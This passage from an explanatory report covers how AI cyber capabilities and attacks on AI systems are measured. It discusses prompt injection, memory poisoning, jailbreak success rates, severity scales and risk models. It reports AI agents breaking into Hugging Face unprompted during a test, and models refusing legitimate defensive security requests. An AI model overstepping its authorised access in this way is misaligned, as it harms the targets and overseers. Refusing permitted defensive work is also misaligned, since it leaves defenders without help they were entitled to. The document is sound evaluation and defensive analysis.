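AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and note that the practice is still inconsistent. McFadyen and colleagues also want the whole protocol described and different generations of models compared at matching budgets. A cyber score can be interpreted only if the report states:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
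- the harness and tools, including any hand-built parts, and whether the testers tuned them to this model or these tasks
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, with scores at several budgets or at least a statement of whether the score was still rising at the limit
- the number of attempts, the feedback after each one, and whether the score is an average or counts the best attempt
- the number and version of the tasks, the model's starting position, and any hints or access it received
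- which defences were running, and whether anyone was there to respond to an attack
- which of the model's safeguards were on
- the number of runs behind each figure, a confidence interval, and the reason for leaving out any run
- whether the agent had internet access, and how the testers isolated and monitored it
- how the testers confirmed each success, and any faults they found in the test afterwards

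## Testing the AI system as a target

Attackers can also target an AI system itself, and testers measure how often such attacks succeed. These scores depend on test conditions, as capability scores do, but success is harder to judge. A CTF flag is either right or wrong, whereas a model can follow half of a planted instruction or give an answer that sounds dangerous but is useless.

### Injection, poisoning and jailbreaks

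An attacker's *prompt injection* reaches the AI system while the system is working for someone else. The user's request can be harmless, and the attacker never has to log in.

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets false information or instructions into those notes, which may influence what the agent does weeks later on a different task.

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as writing malware. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, from those that work on only one or a few.

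A successful attack on a chatbot usually produces text, and a person still has to act on it. Business Standard's *Explained* notes that the risk depends on what the attacker can get the model to do once its safeguards fail. An agent with access to email could forward private messages, and one with a company's passwords could log into other systems. Siddik adds that agents take in untrusted content and keep information between steps, often alongside passwords and network connections. A filter that blocks one bad response doesn't limit what else an agent can do with this access.

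The same model can therefore be a minor risk in one product and a serious one in another. Testing the model alone can show how easily attackers mislead it, but not how much they would gain by doing so.

### Why the published rates don't compare

Siddik collects success rates for prompt injection and memory poisoning that range from 24% to 98%. The lowest is for GPT-4 on the InjecAgent benchmark, and rates on CyberSecEval, another benchmark, were 26% to 41%. The studies used different agents, attacked them through different channels, and didn't all enable the same defences.

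The studies also defined success differently. In a study called MINJA, the attack planted text in the agent's memory in 95% of cases, but the agent took the harmful action in only 70%. For GhostWriter, the figures were 98% and 60%. Which attack looks more effective therefore depends on whether success means storing the text or causing the harmful action. Siddik warns against merging such figures into a single success rate for prompt injection.

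Comparisons are much more reliable within one test. The security company Gray Swan runs many models through the same benchmarks and publishes the results. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps the test items private and gets its attacks from public hacking competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, but this doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor, since its model did worst on this one.

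The phrase "within 15 attacks" matters a great deal. If every attack has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attacks works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

On this assumption, Nemotron's 94.3% corresponds to about 17% per attack, and Gemini's 2.3% to about 0.16%. An attacker who could send Gemini 1,000 such emails would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

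The assumption could easily be wrong, though. Gemini might fail every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, and then further attacks would add almost nothing. Testers could show which is true by publishing the success rate after each number of attacks. The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse measure the chance of a break in *one* attempt, so even two percentages from the same website may not be comparable.

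### Judged success and verified harm

Jailbreak testers often have another AI model grade the answers, because people can't read thousands of them. Riegler and colleagues checked how much these grades can differ from the harm they are supposed to measure.

In January 2026, researchers used five copies of a small model to attack GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The copies sent requests for help with explosives, a phishing email and breaking into a computer, and reused what had worked in earlier rounds. Each target faced 225 attacks. An AI judge scored how fully the target had complied, and one researcher then read every answer the judge had counted as a success.

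| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the AI judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Actionable harmful content according to the human reader | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0%) |

The judge's scores make Claude Sonnet 4 look about two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o, but the human reader found nothing in Claude's answers that would have helped anyone do harm. Many were refusals written in the format the attacker had asked for, and the judge had given credit for the format. A buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both and missed the difference between them.

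Claude and GPT-4o graded each other's answers, so the two judged rates come from different judges. Of the two, GPT-4o was the one that often misclassified refusals as compliance.

The attackers also seemed to improve, as their judged success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 6.7% to 46.7% over the experiment, but they never got anything harmful from the model. They kept the attacks that the judge scored highly, so they had probably learned to produce answers that misled the judge, which is how more effort can make a faulty measurement worse.

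In the human check, one person read each answer once and didn't record the individual decisions, so nobody can tell how consistent those decisions were. The person read only the answers the judge had accepted, so the check could have missed harmful answers that the judge rejected.

Riegler and colleagues therefore had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide. All three rated GPT-4o as more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4. The two that scored every answer put GPT-4o at 42.7% and 44.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 at 11.6% and 4.9%. Even 4.9% is 11 answers, so Claude's zero depends on how strictly one defines "actionable", though the large gap between the models does not.

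Newer models have replaced both targets, so these rates don't show which model to use now. The mismatch between judged success and real harm is more likely to apply to newer models, because other researchers have found it too. In one study that Riegler and colleagues cite, AI judges still counted most answers as successful jailbreaks after the researchers had removed all the facts and left only a malicious tone. Another study found that jailbreaking can reduce a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. A capability score measured with the safeguards off may therefore overstate how capable a jailbroken model would be.

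### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

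Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos for everyone. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, and says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

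Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known, and easy for other public models to find. The administration emphasised that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Both claims can be true, since a credible partner can report a minor problem, but they don't establish how much an attacker would have gained.

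Anthropic later tried to measure the gain by giving the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

This is the right kind of comparison, but it shows only that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. The same technique might have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, which would have been much more serious. To rule this out, testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, states that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but the comparison it reports covers only the flaws from Amazon's report.

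The government lifted the order on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new guardrails and classifiers (automated filters that detect dangerous requests). Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it's hard to see what the government learned in those 18 days that it couldn't have learned before the order.

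### A scale for severity

On 2 July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four features:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
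- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Scorers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

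The rating for capability gain therefore depends on how the model compares with available tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same today would be level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

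An older formula from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN shows what happens without this comparison. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where *V* and *M* are the shares of AI companies and models affected, *R* is the share of subjects to which the attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity, which gives 6.95. One that worked perfectly everywhere would score 10 even if its answers were in any textbook. On Anthropic's scale it would score 0. The 0DIN formula could help developers spot a technique that many of them need to fix, but it would have been little use for deciding whether to suspend Fable 5.

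Someone still has to decide which tools count as available. If a rival's poorly protected model counts, one careless developer lowers the severity rating of every other developer's jailbreaks. The baseline also rises with each new public model, as it does in Meta's and Reflection's comparisons, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe each year. Based on Anthropic's own account of the June jailbreak, Anthropic's scale would probably have rated it 0. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but someone other than the developer should make the comparison with available tools.

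CNAS proposed a different set of four features a few days earlier. One of them, missing from Anthropic's list, is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task by an agent. This is a useful addition for cyberattacks, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer won't let an agent complete a 32-step intrusion.

The industry has since moved towards a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published its first rating framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. A shared scale might not have prevented the June order, since governments can act on more than a severity score, but both sides would have known what to measure.

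### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker sees what gets blocked and tries something else.

In January 2026, according to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours against one of Anthropic's defences and found no universal jailbreak. If these attempts were a random sample of all the attacks anyone will ever try, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 2 in 100,000. But attackers invent new methods, so testing more of the old ones provides little protection. The next month, AISI developed a stronger automated method. In April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because GPT-5.5 is a different company's model, but it suggests that a good record can quickly go out of date.

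AISI also jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and extended the jailbreak to agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a *universal* jailbreak. Both can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on fewer kinds of request than a universal one would, which is another reason to report how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on as well as how often it succeeds.

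The cost of a successful attack is a better measure than pass or fail, because a determined attacker will probably succeed eventually. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

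"Held" means these testers didn't break the model with the methods they used. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mentions research, apparently the same FAR.AI work, in which combinations of simple public techniques broke two of four leading models. A model that resists simple public techniques is safer against casual misuse, but that resistance is much weaker evidence of safety against a well-funded group that develops its own techniques.

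### What a systematic test would specify

A company testing an assistant that reads staff email, opens files and sends messages first has to choose the *asset* it is protecting, such as the customer database. Otherwise, its testers would probably measure how often the assistant says something it shouldn't, which may have little to do with the company's losses.

The testers then specify the *attacker's access*. A stranger can only send an email, whereas a dishonest employee can talk to the assistant directly and see how it responds. A defence that stops the stranger may do nothing against the employee. The testers should also let the attacker *adapt*, within a stated limit on time, money and attempts, and say how much the attacker knows about the defences.

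An attack should count as successful only if it causes *end-to-end harm*, for example if customer records reach an address the attacker controls. Every step before that can fail. Suppose the assistant reads the planted text in 90% of attempts, follows it in 50% of those, finds and sends the records in 60% of those, and the message gets through in 30% of those. The attacker then succeeds in about 8% of attempts. Reporting only the 50% would overstate the danger and hide the easiest improvement, which might be to block messages to unknown addresses.

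Recording each step also shows whether an attack failed because the model resisted it or because the model couldn't carry it out. A weak model may follow every planted instruction but cause little damage because it can't find the records. A more capable model in the same product might follow fewer instructions and still lose more data.

The *cost of the attack* should include the failed attempts, and the testers should note whether any of them would have raised an alarm.

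Finally, the test needs to measure how much the defence reduces the system's usefulness, since an assistant that refuses to open any email can't be attacked through one. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless version to check whether a model refuses that too. The industry group MLCommons measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than in normal use, and all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. A complete test would need both comparisons.

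Even a filter with a low error rate can block many legitimate requests, because most requests are harmless. If 100 out of a million requests come from attackers, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests.

Many of those requests could come from defenders, whose work often looks like an attack. Siddik cites an unreviewed study of tasks from a cyber-defence competition in which models refused 43.8% of requests for help securing systems and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands that Hugging Face's staff had collected. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

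## From test results to real-world risk

A model that solves a test has shown what it can do to that test's targets. The claim that cyberattacks will therefore become more frequent or more damaging needs four more premises:

- *Access*: attackers can get the model, and can get it to help them.
- *Added ability*: the model lets them do something they couldn't do before, or do it more cheaply or more often.
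- *Realism*: what worked on the test's targets also works on real ones.
- *Response*: defenders don't adapt quickly enough to cancel the attackers' gains.

A highly capable model adds little risk if only a few vetted testers can use it, while a mediocre one could add a great deal if anyone can download it and most of the people who do had no hacking skills before. Better tests mainly help by making the test conditions more realistic. Evidence for the other premises in a risk estimate, such as who can use the model and what skills they already have, has to come from outside the test.

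### Developers' thresholds

Most developers define in advance a level of capability at which they expect severe harm to become possible, and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that developers who do this never measure the risk itself, so they can't say how much the safeguards reduce it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares the numbers developers have used in such thresholds. The AI company Magic chose a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, much like Google DeepMind's former critical level. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find. In a test version of its framework, OpenAI suggested rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped this measure for unknown reasons. xAI measures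 harm directly, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These thresholds cover different amounts of the inference from test results to real-world risk. A developer could check Meta's threshold by testing the model alone. Checking Magic's also requires estimating what attackers would have spent without the model, and xAI's depends on all four premises.

OpenAI's current "Critical" threshold for cyber is about capability. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

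- *Zero-days*: without human intervention, the model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
- *Whole attacks*: given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

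OpenAI cited three kinds of evidence. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest, because that benchmark supplies known flaws and both conditions require more than that. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws, the model also found two zero-days by itself and used them in an exploit. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

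This comes close to the zero-day condition, which requires "many" systems, but the published examples involve only one browser, its engine and one operating system. The condition also rules out human intervention. In its own summary, OpenAI says more loosely that the model works "without a person guiding each step". An expert who replaces a faulty target isn't guiding each step but is arguably intervening. On the public evidence, the rating was a judgement call. In September there was even less public evidence for the whole-attack condition, since an exploit is only part of an attack. AISI's later Zero Energy result is more relevant to that condition, despite the models' accidental head start.

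Irregular, OpenAI's outside tester, found that the model's success did not extend to fully hardened targets. Failures on other targets don't contradict OpenAI's success against one hardened browser. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The two do conflict over how general the ability is. Irregular's 226 challenges cover more targets than OpenAI's published examples, so they are better evidence about "many" systems, and they are evidence against the model meeting the zero-day condition as OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI's decision still seems right as a precaution. If it overrated the model, legitimate users faced some delay and inconvenience, whereas underrating it could have put a dangerous tool on general sale. But "Critical" is not a forecast of how many more attacks there will be.

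### Who can use the model

OpenAI's published scores for the model reflect Daybreak Blue access, which is intended for defensive security work, not the default version. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and monitoring, though an attacker can try more than once.

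Restricting access doesn't help if the model attacks something without being asked. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to harm. During a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face with no malicious user involved. To assess this risk, testers have to find out what a model tries to do as well as what it can do.

Restrictions on a closed model also lose much of their effect once an equally capable model is available for download. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. The four-month figure comes from isolated tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

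AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges and can't tell why a model stalls in one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. One obstacle at that point could account for most of the difference between four and seven months.

The estimate was soon tested by a new model. AISI and CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and NIST published the results. The lag depends on which of them one uses:

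- Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of five months.
- It finished the attack in one of ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, which suggests a lag of three months.
- It achieved full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Mythos Preview had managed 18, so on this measure Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with April's best model.

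One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the three-month figure is the least certain. Still, an open-weight model had completed an attack that no model could complete at the start of the year.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Those extra attempts would make up for a low success rate, but not for a step the model can never complete.

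If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, testing a closed model with its safeguards off gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download six months later. AISI says it is unsure whether the gap will change, and its July comparison doesn't show whether open models will make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What AI adds to a person's ability

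Uplift studies directly measure how much an AI adds to people's abilities. In the standard design, researchers randomly give some participants the AI, leave the others with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and have everyone attempt the same tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated.

Few studies of cyberattacks do this. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical people without that background. They all attacked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with Llama 3 405B as well, which is now far behind the leading models. Because everyone got the AI second, the results don't separate its effect from that of an hour's practice. Practice would make the AI look more helpful than it was, but the AI would look less helpful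 if the steps left for the second hour were harder.

A crossover design deals with this problem. In *Helpful or Harmful* (2026), each participant repaired two vulnerable programs by hand and two with a language model, with a limit of 30 minutes per repair. Across the group, every program appeared in both conditions. The study tested defenders, but the same design would work for attackers on a cyber range.

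Small studies can also miss real effects. Suppose a study gives AI to 31 novices and withholds it from another 31, and 30% of those without AI succeed. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 65%. They could easily miss a rise from 30% to 45%, even though that would mean 50% more successful attacks. Unless a study is large, a finding of "no statistically significant uplift", such as the one from RAND's earlier study, is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

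Researchers have run much larger trials on other dangers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams in three groups. They balanced the groups by experience with language models, because people who have never used one may get little help from it.

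Other cyber studies address different questions. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity*, followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on CTF tasks, and compared the results with benchmarks from a national competition. This shows what a novice's experience can be like, but with only one participant, it can't show how much of the result came from the AI. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares AI agents with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The setting is realistic, but the study measures whether AI can replace professionals, not how much it would help them.

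Murray and colleagues point out that uplift studies are expensive, can measure only AI systems that already exist, and are impossible for some attackers, since elite spy agencies won't take part. Choosing a comparison group is also getting harder. Comparing AI users with a group that has only a search engine shows what AI adds in total, but attackers can already download capable models. To measure what a new model adds, researchers would have to give the comparison group the best model already available.

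### AI in real attacks

Records of real attacks avoid the question of whether a test is realistic. During 2025, Google went from reporting time-saving uses of Gemini to reporting new kinds of AI-enabled malware. In May 2026, it reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker who had a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group wrote the exploit to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, and planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack, but the criminals' implementation mistakes probably also interfered. Both may have played a part, so nobody knows how much damage the exploit would have done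 if Google had missed it.

The case shows that some criminals can get a model to help with work that used to require rare expertise. It doesn't show whether this group could have found the flaw without AI, or how common such attacks are. *Google says AI-powered cyberattacks are already here* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the same Google report describes a shift from limited experiments to broader use of AI across the attack chain, by criminals and by state-backed groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia.

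Other companies have published cases too. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report as an example of AI giving attackers meaningful help, and conclude from it that determined attackers can get past the safeguards on leading models.

All these records cover only what somebody detected, and an AI company mostly detects misuse of its own products. Google's zero-day case is partly an exception. Google doesn't believe the hackers used Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, so it must have found them some other way. Even so, investigators are more likely to catch clumsy attackers, and an exploit that worked quietly might never appear in such a report. If a skilled attacker also cleans up the code, investigators may not notice that AI wrote it.

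Other biases could exaggerate the role of AI. Security companies and AI developers get attention for dramatic cases, and an attacker's use of AI makes the news even when the AI contributed little. The number of reported cases would also rise if investigators started looking harder. The reports are good evidence that attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, but researchers can't tell from them how much AI has increased the number of attacks or the damage they cause. To estimate that, they would need to know the total number of attacks, the share that used AI, and how often attackers without AI succeeded.

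### From a benchmark score to expected losses

Murray and colleagues try to fill these gaps with explicit estimates in their risk model. Their most detailed example concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs get in through known flaws in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, and then lock it.

The first task is to estimate the annual damage without AI. From published figures on ransomware, Murray and colleagues estimated that 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year. They estimated the chance of success at each step of the attack and multiplied these to get a 6.4% chance for the whole attack. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so

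10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

Next, they linked each part of this calculation to a benchmark. They used BountyBench, which contains real software flaws, to inform the estimates for getting in, running malicious code and gaining higher privileges. They used Cybench for spreading through the network and locking the data. Some links are weak. They also used Cybench for ransom size because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but acknowledged that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

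The experts then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

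Finally, a computer drew values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. This *Monte Carlo simulation* gives a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. With estimates from simulated experts, the simulation gave a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion in annual losses for the best AI of late 2025, with a most likely value of $103 million. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

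The earlier $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided range whose average is much higher. Their closeness therefore does not show that AI made no difference. The human experts predicted far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The number of gangs is the most uncertain single input, as the estimates without AI show:

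| Input | Low | Most likely | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 7 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | 8 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million | 5 |

With everything else at its most likely value, annual damage would be about $10 million with one gang and $410 million with 40. Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of ten gangs by starting with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware and assuming that roughly 200 were gangs of the right kind. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of the gangs that do so both steal and lock data, and that 29% of that smaller group get in through software flaws. A moderate error in each of these shares could easily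 double or halve the result.

They checked the result against real-world data by scaling up the gangs' income to cover all ransomware criminals. This gave about $600 million in ransoms a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis reported for 2024. However, the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up about four-fifths of the damage in the model.

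The number of gangs is also the input that is hardest to estimate from a benchmark. Murray and colleagues linked it to BountyBench because they expected more people to attempt attacks if AI made the early steps easier. That is plausible, but whether someone becomes a criminal also depends on the profits, the risk of arrest and what other work is available, and no test of a model measures these. Better estimates of the other inputs would help too, since all four main factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total losses in their analysis.

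The method can also produce odd results. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. The ranges were lopsided, so narrowing them lowered their averages. Part of the reduction therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

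*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls the output of this method "actionable", a stronger claim than Murray and colleagues make. The model's dollar totals are probably less reliable than its comparisons, such as its estimate that AI increases attacks on small companies much more than attacks on large ones.

The model leaves out two of the four premises. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates are too high if safeguards work. It also leaves out defenders' responses, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. On the other hand, it can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which could make the estimates too low.

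A second model, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), also sets defenders' gains from AI to zero. It calculates the extra attacks due to AI as a fraction of existing attacks, which could give much too low an estimate. If agents can carry out attacks by themselves, the number of attacks will depend less on how many criminals there are and more on how much computing they can pay for. The paper recommends estimating the effects of AI from controlled tests on cyber ranges and records of misuse as well as from experts' judgement. According to the paper, the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are likely to become a particularly valuable source.

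## What defenders can do with the results

A security manager can't use an estimate of national losses to decide what to fix first. A raw test score is hardly more useful, as Rodriguez and colleagues argued with their example of a model that does well on reverse-engineering puzzles.

Their records of misuse help explain why. Some attackers asked for help reverse engineering the security software that companies run on their machines. The same skill would help someone work out which flaw a patch fixes. A company worried about attackers getting past its security software should check that it would notice an intruder who had done so, while one worried about attackers studying patches should install them faster. Anti-reverse-engineering tools, the purchase in the example, mainly protect the code of companies that sell software. The right response therefore depends on what attackers would do with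 the skill and which defences the company already has.

### Four uses

Rodriguez and colleagues propose four ways for defenders to use results from their framework.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps in coverage | Test results sorted by attack phase, and the organisation's defences in each phase | Phases where AI helps attackers and the defences are thin |
| Targeting mitigations | Those gaps, with the likelihood and consequences of misuse | Specific safeguards, and tests of how well they hold |
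| Emulating AI-assisted attackers | A known group's techniques, records of how attackers use AI, and estimates of what AI saves them | A plan for a realistic practice attack |
| Measuring a defence by imposed cost | What an AI-assisted attack costs with the defence and without it | How much the defence adds to the attacker's costs |

In DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security, so the gaps seemed to be in installation and command and control. A company could sensibly have checked whether it would notice an intruder who switched off security software or hid traffic in encrypted connections, but the result came from too few puzzles to justify moving money away from other defences. GPT-6 Astra later improved greatly at exploiting real software but hardly at all at evasion, so a company has to redo this comparison for each new generation of models.

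Rodriguez and colleagues list three mitigations: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering misuse and preparing response protocols. Most of these are jobs for the model's developer. A hospital can't retrain Gemini, so it has to use the results to choose controls for its own network, and the framework provides little help with that.

There is some confusion about which phases to defend. Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise the phases where AI cuts the attacker's costs. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI’s Cyber Weaknesses* drew nearly the opposite lesson from their work, that defenders should concentrate on phases where AI is still weak, because attackers will have had no help from AI there.

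Based on the averages from the survey of Google's experts, the cost of an attack falls from about 100 to 68 if AI makes weaponization ten times cheaper, and weaponization then accounts for less than 4 of the 68. A control that doubles the remaining work of weaponization adds only about 5% to the cost of the attack, while doubling the work of the last phase, actions on objectives, adds 26%. This supports SecurityWeek's reading. But a control that makes the AI useless for weaponization, forcing the attacker back to human labour, adds 47%. Defending a phase where AI is strong can therefore be the better choice if the control removes the AI's advantage, but a bad one if it only slightly increases the AI's work.

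AI's weak points also don't last. SecurityWeek based its advice on challenges that Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't solve, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the hard ones.

In *adversary emulation*, a red team (people hired to attack their own side) stages a practice attack using the known techniques of a particular group. The defender learns which steps its people and software notice. In 2025, MITRE emulated the criminal group Scattered Spider from initial access to data theft, including a move from a company's own machines into Amazon's cloud, according to Sophos' *Game of clones*.

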